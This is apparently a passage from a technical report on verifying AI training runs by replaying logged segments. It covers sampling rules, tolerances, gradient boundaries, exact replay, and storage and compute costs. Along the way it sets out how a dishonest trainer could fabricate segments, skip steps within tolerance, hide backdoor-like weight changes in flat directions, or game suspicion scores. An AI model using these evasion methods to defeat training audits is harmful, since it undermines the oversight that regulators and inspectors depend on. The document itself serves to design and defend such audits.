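| 247 | 30 | 93% |
| 208 | 69 | 89% |
| 138 | 139 | 76% |
| 55 | 222 | 43% |

The argument assumes that the trainer can make fabricated segments look ordinary. If some kind of fabrication always leaves a trace in the log, scoring can beat the 95% limit. The choice between random selection and scoring therefore depends on how hard it is for the trainer to make fabricated segments score as ordinary.

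Under the original rule of Jia and colleagues, the inspector ranks the segments in each pass through the training data by how far the weights moved and replays those with the largest movements. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, and that a forger's errors would be easiest to detect in large ones. But relying on a score alone is dangerous because, without randomness, a trainer can work out from its own log which segments the inspector will replay. Shavit notes that later papers demonstrated false records that evade the original check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead has the inspector draw segments uniformly at random, using its own secret randomness.

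Ranking segments by movement still helps detect joined runs. Replaying the right segment can expose the false transition, and a uniform random sample of 277 segments has only a 14% chance of including that segment.

### When some segments are worth more

Giving every segment an equal chance of being replayed is not the best choice if some segments are worth more to the trainer than others. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) analyses a similar problem, in which a defender positions detectors and an attacker chooses targets. The expected number of undetected attacks is the sum, over all targets, of the chance that the attacker strikes the target undetected. If the targets differ in value, the attacker will prefer valuable ones with weak protection, so the defender should protect the valuable targets more heavily.

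For a training log, let vᵢ be what the trainer gains by fabricating segment i, and G the smallest total gain that the audit must catch. The inspector selects each segment independently with probability

pᵢ = 1 − exp(−c vᵢ)

The chance of missing a fabricated segment is then exp(−c vᵢ). The chance of missing all of them is the product, exp(−cG), whichever segments the trainer uses to reach G. A detection probability of 95% requires c = 3/G. When pᵢ is small, it is close to c vᵢ, so a segment worth twice as much gets about twice the chance of selection.

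In the earlier case where the last 100 segments take five times as much compute as the others, G is 24 ordinary segments. The formula gives selection probabilities of 11.7% for an ordinary segment and 46% for a long one. On average, about 223 ordinary segments and 46 long ones are replayed, almost the same as when the two phases are sampled as separate strata. A long segment is about four times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one, rather than five, because selection probability is nearly proportional to compute only when the probability is low.

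Value can also depend on what the model learns during a phase. Suppose the last 100 segments of the original example run contain safety training that a regulator requires, and skipping even five of them would matter. Only about 14 of the 277 uniform draws fall in that phase, but the inspector needs to replay 45 of its segments for a 95% chance of catching at least one of five fabricated ones. The inspector should therefore add about 31 replays there.

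The inspector can publish selection rates based on the value of cheating in each segment without weakening the audit, because no segment is then a better place to cheat than another. This works only if the inspector has estimated those values correctly, which may be impossible for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues produced a strong effect at each of the three points in training that they tried, so no phase is obviously safe to check less.

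### Scores that the inspector calculates

A score is harder to fool if the inspector calculates it from the committed checkpoints and the declared data. The movement and memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues work this way. For a training example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

Held-out data is data that the trainer set aside and never trained on. If the model trained on d during segment i, M should rise between the checkpoints at the start and end of that segment.

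The size of this rise also gives a rough upper limit on how much declared data the trainer left out. Examples the trainer left out should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the 10th percentile of held-out examples. If only 0.5% of a segment's declared examples fall below that level, the trainer left out at most about 5% of the segment's declared data.

The inspector can run these tests on a random 1% of the data in every segment. This takes four sets of loss calculations: the segment's examples at both of its checkpoints, a sample of held-out examples, and a sample from the whole run. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the run's compute. In the example run, that is the same as replaying about 27 segments. The inspector also has to read the weights at all 2,001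 checkpoints, about 6.7 PB of data, whereas a replay needs only the checkpoints at either end of its segment.

With this modest amount of compute, the tests detect joined runs, omitted data and large undeclared additions, but not small additions confined to a few segments or small changes to the weights.

The memorisation test also gets weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. The signal had faded by the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, but it was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for audits of large models. Choi and colleagues tested only language models and suggest that the method may need adjusting for models that train many times on the same data.

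The movement test needs a standard for how far the weights should move in an honest segment, and that distance changes as training proceeds. Choi and colleagues compare each segment with its neighbours and suggest replaying some segments to establish a baseline, but they leave the threshold for suspicion to future work. They also warn that a trainer might use undeclared settings to hide large movements.

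A forger can't pass both tests by simply inventing numbers, because the weights must have moved a plausible distance and show traces of the declared data. But nobody has proved that producing such weights takes as much computation as honest training, and Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal. An inspector can use them to find segments worth replaying, but shouldn't make fewer uniform draws when the tests find nothing suspicious.

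### Scores that rely on the trainer's reports

The evidence is much worse for scores based on figures that the trainer reports. Nguyen and colleagues recorded at least 15 statistics for each batch, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the spread of its values. The inspector trained its own reference model and used the statistics from that training to train three detectors to recognize honest training. The detectors were a neural network for finding unusual sequences and two standard methods for finding outliers.

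The simulated forger trained honestly for part of the run, then filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of its own genuine statistics. None of the detectors could tell these runs from honest ones. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, they gave the fabricated run the higher suspicion score at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so no threshold on the score would produce a useful test.

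The same statistics did reveal other kinds of tampering. When Nguyen and colleagues corrupted the training labels for the particle-physics classifier, the neural detector scored the corrupted run as more suspicious than an honest one 98% of the time. The network that reconstructed handwritten digits has no labels, so they inverted the pixels of some images instead, and the detector scored that run as more suspicious 100% of the time.

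In another attack, they reversed the sign of a random share s of the values in each gradient. This should multiply one of the statistics, which measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction, by

(1 − 2s)²

Reversing 30% of the values should therefore cut the statistic to 16% of its level in an honest run, and a simple threshold detected every such run. Reversing 10% should cut it to only 64%. The threshold detected 29% of those runs for the photograph classifier and none for the other two networks.

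These successes depended on truthful reports from a trainer who was otherwise cheating. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could pass by submitting statistics from a separate honest run. Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in their own score. When they replaced the figures for the altered steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps reached the top 15%, and the number of draws the scored sample needed rose from 74 back to 92.

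Xia and colleagues' system replays a training step and compares the result with the reported figures. In one audit, it rejected a step whose reported weight change was zero because the replay gave 0.085. This check catches false figures only in the steps that the inspector replays, and false figures can make the inspector less likely to select a step.

Nguyen and colleagues' scoring also takes far more compute than the replays. The inspector has to train a full-length reference model, so full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. The ten random replays took less than 1.5 seconds. The replays alone were as accurate as the full system on two of the three networks and slightly more accurate on the third, the photograph classifier, where the statistics led the full system to reject more honest runs.

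### Keeping the scoring rule secret

A trainer can't easily avoid a score it doesn't know about. Shavit points out that the trainer must commit to its log before learning how inspectors will check it, so inspectors could build a secret collection of tests. The IAEA also keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret.

Tax authorities have long used the same idea. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to help decide which ones to audit. According to an internal email reproduced in Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), federal law allows the agency to withhold these scores. The agency updates its scoring formulas with data from random audits conducted by its National Research Program. Its inspector general, TIGTA (2009), found that audits of individual returns selected with the updated formulas were becoming more productive.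 Uniform replays could provide similar data for improving the scores of training segments.

If the trainer chooses which segments to fabricate independently of the secret score, drawing segments by score is no worse than drawing them uniformly, by the same argument that gave the 95% limit. It is worse only if fabricated segments tend to score low, either because the trainer has guessed the scoring rule or because that kind of fabrication looks ordinary, as the skipped updates did.

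An auditor's method of choosing segments is hard to keep secret over repeated audits, because each audit shows the trainer which segments the auditor checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* discusses this risk for a client that chooses blocks of computation to check according to the attack it fears most, such as checking the blocks where data enters the model if it is worried about poisoned data. If the client starts checking before training ends, the trainer may notice the pattern and tamper elsewhere. The paper proposes that the client wait until the trainer has committed to the whole run, change strategies often, or return to uniform sampling.

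A secret rule also makes it harder for the trainer to check that the inspector is acting fairly. A hostile inspector could claim that the segments with the most valuable trade secrets had scored highest. To limit this, the inspector could commit to the scoring program before receiving the log and later reveal it to an arbitrator both sides trust. The arbitrator could then recompute the scores, but a program written to target trade secrets might still be hard to recognise.

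### A uniform floor with scored replays on top

An inspector can get the benefits of both methods by choosing the number of uniform draws as if there were no scores, then adding scored replays. For the example run, the procedure would be:

1. After the trainer commits to the log, draw 277 segments uniformly from all 2,000, or more if the sensitivity is below 100%.
2. Add replays in any phase where a smaller fabrication would matter, using rates that can be public.
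3. Run Choi and colleagues' tests on every segment.
4. Replay the most suspicious segments that are not already in the sample, up to a limit set in advance, such as 30.

With 30 scored replays and no additions in step 2, the inspector replays 307 segments, or 15.4% of the run. The tests bring the total to 16.7%, compared with 13.9% for the uniform draws alone. The chance of detection is at least 95% even if the trainer knows every score and avoids all the scored replays.

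An inspector limited to 277 replays could still use 30 of them on scored segments. This would lower the detection probability slightly, to 93%, if the trainer avoids those segments, but it would make the inspector much more likely to catch joined runs. Using most of the replays on scored segments, as Xia and colleagues did in their tests, would be a poor choice for an audit that must work against a trainer who knows the rule.

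The inspector should record which replayed segments were chosen uniformly at random and which were chosen by suspicion score. Only the random segments can be used to estimate how much of the whole run is false, because the scored segments were chosen for being unusual. The scored segments may also include more honest segments with large numerical differences, so the inspector should examine a mismatch among them as carefully as any other.

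## Segment length, tolerance and what a replay can miss

Sample sizes that assume a replay always detects a fabricated segment are valid only for fabrications that change the result by more than the tolerance. The tolerance has to exceed the differences between honest replays. Those differences usually grow from step to step, so longer segments usually need a larger tolerance.

### Why longer segments need looser tolerances

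Rounding differences between chips can noticeably change a finished model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeating a run on one type of GPU gave identical results, but the three types produced models with accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. The distance between the models' weights grew during training.

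The chip count and number format also affect a model's outputs. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter language model across four GPUs instead of two. This changed some of the model's next-token predictions even before any training, and 18 times as many in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

These differences can compound from one step to the next. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that systems of this kind can diverge at exponential rates. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Real growth is less regular. In the experiments in *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022), rounding differences grew rapidly and then levelled off, and at small enough learning rates they shrank.

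An inspector therefore can't copy a tolerance from another audit. According to Jia and colleagues, it depends on the hardware, model, dataset, training settings and checkpoint interval, among other things. They suggest starting with the average size of a few weight updates, but a tolerance that large could hide a change to a whole training step. An inspector can set the tolerance more safely by replaying honest segments of the planned length and measuring how far they drift.

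### Setting a tolerance on weight distance

Nguyen and colleagues define the error, e, as the distance between the replayed end R and the logged end E, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. To set the tolerance, their inspector trains a model of its own, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest e by ten. For the photograph classifier, whose GPU computations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

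The fabricated segment that passed with an error of 0.58, under a tolerance of 0.65, was missing the last 15 of its 50 steps. That error is close to what a random walk would give. Successive batches pull the weights in different directions, and in a purely random walk the distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the error would be √(15/50) = 0.55. If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, it would have been 15/50, or 0.30.

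A trainer could repeat this trick throughout the run by training for 35 steps, logging them as 50, and starting the next segment from there. This would save 30% of the compute. Every segment would be fabricated, but if they all scored about 0.58, every replay would pass.

Multiplying the largest honest error by three instead of ten would have given a tolerance of about 0.2 and caught the segment. But a tighter tolerance rejects more honest work, and about 3% of the honest runs of this network already failed the replay test. A single reference run evidently gives a poor estimate of how much honest replays vary. An inspector would do better to measure several runs on each kind of machine it plans to use.

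Longer segments weaken a weight-distance test because honest drift has more time to grow and a small fabrication makes up less of the total movement. The random-walk estimate gives an error of 0.2 for skipping four steps in a 100-step segment, but 0.045 for skipping four in a 2,000-step segment.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing gradients. After the replay, the inspector computes the gradient at R and at E on the same batch of data. For a small gap between the two sets of weights, the gradients differ by approximately

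∇L(E) − ∇L(R) ≈ H (E − R)

where H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in each direction. Two weight changes of equal size can have very different effects. One in a direction where H is 100 times larger produces a gradient difference 100 times larger, although a weight-distance test would treat them alike.

A gradient has one value for each trainable weight, and when the inspector compares gradients, a single overall distance can hide large differences in a few of these values. Su and colleagues therefore set a separate limit at each of many percentiles of the differences, from smallest to largest. They set these limits for both absolute differences and differences relative to the size of the gradient. A segment passes only if it stays within every limit.

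They call this set of limits the boundary and calibrate it before the trainer starts:

1. Train honestly for a few segments of the planned length, such as five.
2. Replay those segments on different kinds of chip. Su and colleagues used ten GPU types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.
3. For each gradient value, record the largest difference that any honest replay produced.
4. Calculate the percentiles of these differences and multiply them by three as a safety margin.

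Replay detected all four of the shortcuts described earlier, such as dropping part of each batch, with differences well above the boundary. With one-step segments, the differences were typically between about 700 and 2.4 million times the boundary, depending on the model and the shortcut. The smallest ratio came from changing one token of the input to Qwen3-4B.

Su and colleagues also tested a provider that knew the boundary and tried to stay within it. At each of 100 steps, this provider used the gradient

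G = G_normal + λ G_target

where G_target pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, and λ is as large as the check allows. For each model, they picked 100 examples that it had only just got right, which made the attack easier. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B and all of them on the other two models. Under the gradient boundary it changed none.

They then repeated the attack against a plain weight-distance test, whose tolerance was the largest distance between honest replays. The table shows the share of targeted changes that this test let through. The gradient boundary let none through at any of these segment lengths.

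| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%. The small size of the effect is more reassuring. On Qwen3-4B, the unchecked attack raised the model's score for the wrong answer by 0.62 on average, while the attack that stayed within the boundary raised it by about 0.000003.

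Xia and colleagues object that any tolerance lets a trainer accumulate small hidden shifts. If the effect of those 100 steps accumulated at the same rate over all 200,000 steps of the example run, the score would rise by about 0.007, roughly 1% of the unchecked effect. But this estimate extends a short fine-tuning test to a much longer run, so it can't rule out accumulation.

### What the gradient boundary can miss

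Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations that produce a gradient difference above the boundary. Their formula suggests that a trainer might stay below it by moving the weights in directions where H is close to zero, since even large moves there can leave the gradient almost unchanged. Because a public rule fixes the comparison batch in advance, the trainer could look for weight changes that hardly affect the gradient on that batch. A backdoor might be one such change, because the batch is unlikely to contain its trigger.

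The provider in the tests moved the weights straight towards its target and did not search for flat directions. An inspector could make that search harder by drawing the comparison batch at random after the trainer commits to the log. The inspector could also add a weight-distance test to the gradient test, because it would still detect a large movement in a flat direction.

The boundary is also empirical, so it may fail when conditions change. Honest replays stayed within it even in Su and colleagues' largest test, which had about 1 billion trainable parameters, but pretraining a model of 830 billion parameters from scratch is a very different computation.

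The boundary was fairly stable in the settings tested. Without the safety margin, a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the margin, it transferred between three Nvidia GPUs without false rejections. It was less reliable when the dataset changed. A boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments trained on general instructions, and at that rate most honest trainers would fail an audit of 277 replays. The reverse transfer caused no rejections. The inspector should therefore calibrate on the data that the trainer will use.

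Honest gradient differences were usually largest early in training. Calibrating the boundary on early segments reduces false rejections later, but makes the boundary looser than later segments need. In a long run, the inspector could calibrate a separate boundary for each phase.

### Removing the tolerance with bit-exact replay

If a replay can reproduce the logged checkpoint bit for bit, the inspector needs no tolerance. The inspector hashes the replayed checkpoint and compares the result with the trainer's commitment, so any fabrication that changes even one bit fails the check. Sensitivity is then close to 100% for every kind of tampering within a segment, and it doesn't fall as segments get longer.

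Approximate replays could entirely miss small additions of undeclared data, such as the 250 documents scattered over about 235 segments of the example run. An exact replay of any affected segment would almost certainly expose the addition, and 24 replays would have a 95% chance of including at least one such segment.

This requires tighter control over how the trainer computes. The simplest approach is to use the same type of chip and the same software for training and replay, with operations that always add numbers in the same order. Ordinary deterministic settings guarantee reproducible results only under such conditions. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the guarantee for PyTorch, a widely used training framework, covers a single release on a single platform. Some developers of large models already accept such limits for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4*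 (2026) describes a training system with deterministic operations, which help with debugging, and reports minimal loss of speed.

Matching results across different chips takes more work. *OPEN-1B* fixes the order of every sum and makes all chips follow the same rounding rules, including those of the least capable chip. Rhyner and colleagues instead make sums exact, so their order no longer matters. Many sums in 4-bit training are already exact, and the researchers' system recomputes any that it cannot confirm are exact.

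Srivastava and colleagues train at higher precision than the final model needs and round after each operation. When a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer logs the direction and the inspector rounds the same way. A dishonest trainer could choose some of those directions to its advantage, but it could only reach results that the declared data and settings could have produced.

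| Method | Where results matched bit for bit | Effect on training time | Test of exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Same chip type and software | 13–50% longer | Fine-tuning, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% longer | Up to 117 million parameters |
| Rhyner and colleagues | One AMD and one Nvidia GPU type | 12–61% longer for larger inputs, 4-bit format only | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps |
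| *OPEN-1B* | Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long | Any step of a full run, 1.6 billion parameters |

Another option is to simulate the trainer's chip, which requires no change to the trainer's software. *Hawkeye* (2026) simulates a GPU's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the GPU's exactly in 100,000 random tests. The matrices were only 16 by 16, and a training step also includes other operations that the inspector would have to reproduce.

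Exact replay is better when the inspector can specify the trainer's software in advance and has access to the same chips. An inspector who arrives after an ordinary run has finished usually has to use a tolerance.

### Choosing the segment length

With a tolerance, the length of the segments becomes a security setting. Su and colleagues recommend the longest segment that keeps two measured risks within limits fixed in advance:

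s* = the largest s for which F(s) ≤ F_max and A(s) ≤ A_max

Here s is the number of steps per segment, F(s) is the rate at which the boundary rejects honest work, and A(s) is the strongest manipulation that passes. They prefer long segments because the trainer then stores fewer checkpoints. They suggest a λ of about 10⁻⁴ as a guide for A_max, so the trainer can add at most a ten-thousandth of the target gradient to each update.

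For the example run, the inspector could try lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps. At each length it would calibrate a boundary, test it on fresh honest segments, and run the strongest attacks it can devise. The value of A(s) is only as reliable as those attacks, so a length that passes against a simple attacker may fail against a more inventive one.

The rule also does not account for how segment length affects sampling. With 1,000-step segments, the example run would have only 200 segments, so fabricating 1% of the run would mean fabricating two segments. The inspector would have to replay 155 segments, or 78% of the run, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one fabricated segment, compared with 14% for 100-step segments. An inspector who wants to catch small frauds may therefore need segments much shorter than the maximum length the tolerance allows.

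## What the audit costs in compute and storage

An audit by replay has two main costs. The inspector has to repeat part of the training, and the trainer has to keep every checkpoint that the inspector might ask for. If the inspector replays n of the run's N segments, the compute spent on replay, as a fraction of the original run's, is

replay share = n / N

If each checkpoint takes up c bytes, the trainer has to store about

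storage = N × c

The replay share times the storage is n × c, which doesn't contain N. The number of replays hardly depends on segment length unless fabrication is very rare, so cutting the run into more segments lowers the replay share and raises the storage in the same proportion. The table shows this for the example run at f = 1% and P = 95%.

| Steps per segment | Segments | Replays | Replay share | Storage |
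|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 155 | 77.5% | 2 PB |
| 100 | 2,000 | 277 | 13.9% | 20 PB |
| 10 | 20,000 | 296 | 1.5% | 200 PB |
| 1 | 200,000 | 298 | 0.15% | 2,000 PB |

The storage column assumes checkpoints of 10 TB, which is realistic for a large model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, so its checkpoints would take up 8 TB at 12 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek kept Adam's two averages at two bytes each, which reduces the size to 5.4 TB. The training state of Kimi K3, a newer model, probably takes up 10 to 20 TB.

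The amount of data the trainer sends to the inspector stays nearly constant. Each replay needs the checkpoints at both ends of the segment, which total 20 TB, so 277 replays require about 5.5 PB and 296 require 5.9 PB. If replay is exact, the inspector can check the ending checkpoint by its hash, so the trainer sends only half as much data.

### How many segments to cut the run into

Disks are usually much cheaper than the chips that train a model, which favours short segments. Let R be the price of the run's compute and s the price of storing one byte until the audit ends. The total cost is

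N c s + R n / N

Treating n as constant, this is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

N = √(nR / cs)

Suppose the run costs $1 billion and storage costs $50 per terabyte. With 2,000 segments, the trainer spends $1 million on storage and the inspector spends $139 million on replay. With 20,000 segments, the trainer spends $10 million and the inspector $15 million. Their combined spending is lowest at about 24,000 segments, where each spends around $12 million and the total is 2.4% of the price of the run.

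Short segments also permit a stricter tolerance, but the trainer has to save and hash checkpoints more often during the run. If the example run lasts 60 days and has 20,000 segments, the trainer has to write a 10 TB checkpoint every 4.3 minutes, or 39 GB per second. That is a modest load for a cluster of 10,000 chips, each of which holds about 1 GB of the checkpoint. In a small run with very fast steps, saving and hashing can take longer than the training.

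### Measured costs in one system

Su and colleagues measured these costs for outsourced fine-tuning. They timed the operations on one GPU and used the results to model a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The run uses the simplest kind of optimizer, which has no running averages to save. A committee of five auditors replays each chosen segment.

Auditing 5% of the run added 14.3% to the compute it needed when segments were 2,000 steps long, but multiplied that compute by 16.5 when each segment was a single step. Moving from one-step to 2,000-step segments also cut the checkpoints the trainer had to keep from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, and the data sent to each auditor from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB.

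The overhead exceeds the audited fraction partly because five auditors repeat the same work. Each auditor must also load the checkpoints, check them against the commitment, reconstruct the batches and calculate two more gradients for the comparison. The two gradients add little to a replay of 2,000 steps, but they take about twice as much work as replaying a single step. The timings imply that the committee spent around 24 seconds on each audited one-step segment, compared with about 0.12 seconds to train a step.

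Commitments are the other large source of overhead when segments are short. If each segment is one step long, the trainer has to hash its weights a million times. The measurements, extrapolated to an audit that replays nothing, still give an overhead of about five times the training compute.

The 14.3% figure is probably too low for planning another audit. Five auditors who each replay 5% of a run would add 25% if they worked at the speed of the original training, and Su and colleagues don't explain why their total is smaller. They also leave out the compute needed to calibrate the tolerance. They suggest calibrating with five honest segments, replayed on ten types of GPU. With 2,000-step segments, this would take 110,000 steps, or 11% of the run. An inspector can spread that compute over several audits if the same tolerance remains valid.

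A 5% audit is also weak when the segments are so long, because it covers only 25 of 500 segments and has a 23% chance of detection when f = 1%. Su and colleagues rely on a financial deposit to make up for low detection rates. The next table shows what a 95% chance would require, extrapolated from their timings.

| Steps per segment | Segments | Replays | Added cost | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
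| 2,000 | 500 | 225 | 127% | 46.5 GiB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 258 | 76% | 93 GiB |
| 500 | 2,000 | 277 | 44% | 186 GiB |
| 100 | 10,000 | 294 | 19% | 0.9 TiB |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 299 | 520% | 90.6 TiB |

Of these segment lengths, 100 steps is by far the cheapest. Su and colleagues recommend 2,000 steps because they hold the audited fraction constant, which always makes longer segments look cheaper. An inspector who holds the detection probability constant should choose much shorter segments.

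Comparing two gradients includes computing percentiles of their differences, which took 7.3 seconds per check with all 24.9 million values. A random sample of 200,000 values took 0.035 seconds and gave almost the same percentiles. The auditors draw this sample after the commitment, as they do with the segments.

### Deleting checkpoints during the run

The trainer can save storage if the inspector draws segments in stages and the trainer deletes the rest after each draw. For runs with 25 passes through the data, Nguyen and colleagues found that drawing after each pass cuts peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For a particle-physics classifier with 300,000 parameters, peak storage fell from 2,312 MB to 140 MB.

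If the model trains on its data only once, the trainer needs another way to divide the run. In the example run of 20,000 segments, the trainer could commit after each stage of 100 segments. It would have to store 1 PB for the current stage, plus the checkpoints for segments already drawn, which would reach 5.9 PB by the end. Peak storage would be about 7 PB instead of 200 PB. If the inspector replayed each stage's segments immediately, the trainer could delete those checkpoints too and would never need much more than 1 PB.

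The replay share remains 1.5%, so this saves a lot of storage with almost no extra compute. But the inspector has to take part throughout the run, and must select each segment independently so that the trainer can't tell when the checks are over. Deletion also means that an inspector who finds a mismatch in the last month can't replay more segments from the first month.

### Regenerating checkpoints on request

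The trainer can also save storage by keeping a hash of every checkpoint but a full copy of only some. If the inspector draws a segment whose starting checkpoint is missing, the trainer loads the last full copy before it and trains forward to the start of the segment. The hash shows whether the regenerated checkpoint is the one the trainer committed to.

If the trainer keeps every k-th checkpoint, it has to regenerate (k − 1)/2 segments per draw on average. The extra compute, as a share of the run, is therefore

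n(k − 1) / 2N

For the example run with 20,000 segments and k = 10, the trainer's work comes to 6.7%, or slightly less in practice because two draws that follow the same full checkpoint can share some of it. The inspector's work adds 1.5%, for a total of 8.1%, and the run needs 20 PB of storage. If the same 20 PB were used for 2,000 ordinary segments, the replay share would be 13.9%. The inspector benefits most, since the trainer does more than four fifths of the work on hardware it already has.

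Regeneration takes a lot of compute if the full copies are too far apart. With k = 100, storage falls to 2 PB, but the formula gives 73% extra compute. Even after allowing for shared work, the trainer would have to repeat almost half the run.

Liu and Sharma give a formula for choosing k when saving a state also takes time. Let γ be the cost of saving one state, ε the cost of repeating one training step, and p the chance that the inspector selects a step. The average cost per step is

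γ/k + ½εp(k − 1)

which is lowest at k = √(2γ/εp). If saving a state takes half as long as a training step and the inspector selects 1% of steps, the trainer should save every tenth state. Saving and regenerating then add 9.5% to the cost of a step, compared with 50% for saving every state.

Regeneration works only if the trainer's software reproduces its results exactly. If a single bit differs, the hash of the regenerated checkpoint won't match the commitment, and an honest trainer will appear to have cheated. The trainer also has to keep the same type of chip and the same software available until the audit ends.

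### Checking steps while their state is in memory

Liu and Sharma avoid storing checkpoints for the audit by replaying each selected step immediately. Their system runs on the trainer's own machines and follows the same sequence at every step:

1. Record fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The fingerprint of the weights comes from multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the result.
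2. Copy the optimizer state to the host computer's ordinary memory while the GPU carries out the training step.
3. Record fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. Use the records and a secret key to decide at random whether to replay the step, with a probability of 1%.
5. If the step isn't selected, free the memory and continue.
6. If it is selected, recover the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, reload the old optimizer state and run the step again. Then compare the results with the records.

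The subtraction in the last step saves memory. A simpler design would keep the old and new versions of the weights and optimizer state on the GPU, in case the system selected the step. Training software normally overwrites the old versions to make room.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%. Replaying 1% of the steps should take only about 1% of the compute, so most of the extra time must come from keeping records. A breakdown for a model with 100 million parameters supports this, since copying the optimizer state and writing records caused most of the delay. Replaying fewer steps would therefore save very little time. In the example run, replaying 0.15% of the steps would catch fabrication at f = 1% with 95% probability if a replay always exposes a fabricated step, but the trainer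 would still have to record every step.

The overhead may also depend on how the trainer divides the work. In this test, the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, and the system could copy the optimizer state during those exchanges. Liu and Sharma found that the overhead grew roughly in line with model size up to 2 billion parameters, but the example run's model is about 400 times larger than that.

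The saving in storage depends on the trust assumption described earlier, that the trainer can't break the obfuscated program on its own machines. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent based on Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the program and produce a valid but false record, and it failed after eight hours. That is weak evidence of security, and they acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional audit. Their design could use cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation, but they chose obfuscation for the practical system because it is faster.

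### The price of reproducible software

Regenerating checkpoints and comparing replays by hash both require deterministic software, which returns the same bits each time. If that software is slower, it slows every step of the run, including steps that nobody replays. A 20% slowdown would use more compute than replaying 277 segments of the example run. A trainer who regenerates checkpoints to save storage could easily lose more from the slowdown than it gains from the saved storage.

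Most of the exact-replay systems described earlier made training take 12–61% longer, but *OPEN-1B*, which works across very different chips, made it take more than five times as long. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, earlier work found that fixing the order of additions reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, though that figure comes from software for running models rather than training them. The best evidence for large-scale training is still *DeepSeek-V4*, which reports a minimal loss of speed but gives no percentage.

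Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is one source of the delay. *DASH* (2026) explains that deterministic software has had two ways to calculate attention's gradients. It can make separate passes over the data, reading some of it twice, or store partial results and add them up later, which takes more memory and an extra operation. *DASH* proposes a schedule that reduces the delay.

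Reinforcement learning adds to the compute an audit needs, because the model generates its own training examples and the inspector has to reproduce those too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic text generation took 34% longer than ordinary generation, down from 62% in an earlier version by another developer, Thinking Machines. These figures are probably out of date, because *Detent* (2026) describes a way to make generation reproducible on several GPUs at close to normal speed. The method prevents the other requests in a batch from affecting which version of an operation the software chooses.

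Recording extra information can add even more overhead than deterministic software. Su and colleagues estimated that, for their fine-tuning run, Srivastava and colleagues' method of logging rounding decisions would add 4.75 times as much overhead as their own method and require 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer. The main reason is that the logging method records decisions throughout the model, even when training changes only a small part of it.

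Cankaya proposes leaving the trainer's software mostly unchanged and having the inspector do the extra work. The trainer records the chip type, software versions, batch sizes and how it divided the work among chips. The inspector uses these records to simulate the original order of the additions on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated the simulation for a 4-billion-parameter model generating text, but it is slow and doesn't yet cover training.

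### Slower and duplicate replays

The replay share assumes that one inspector replays each segment once, on hardware as efficient as the trainer's. If a replay takes κ times as much compute as the original segment, and m separate parties each carry it out, the inspector's costs rise to

κ m n / N

Both factors could be well above 1 in an agreement between rival states. Cankaya's design requires at least three separate clusters, one trusted by each side and one trusted by a third party, because neither side would trust the other's chips. Simulating the trainer's chip on an ordinary processor could make κ much larger. The table shows the effect on the example run.

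| Replay arrangement | 2,000 segments | 20,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| One replay on equivalent chips | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Three replays on equivalent chips | 42% | 4.4% |
| One replay at ten times the compute | 139% | 15% |
| Three replays at ten times the compute | 416% | 44% |

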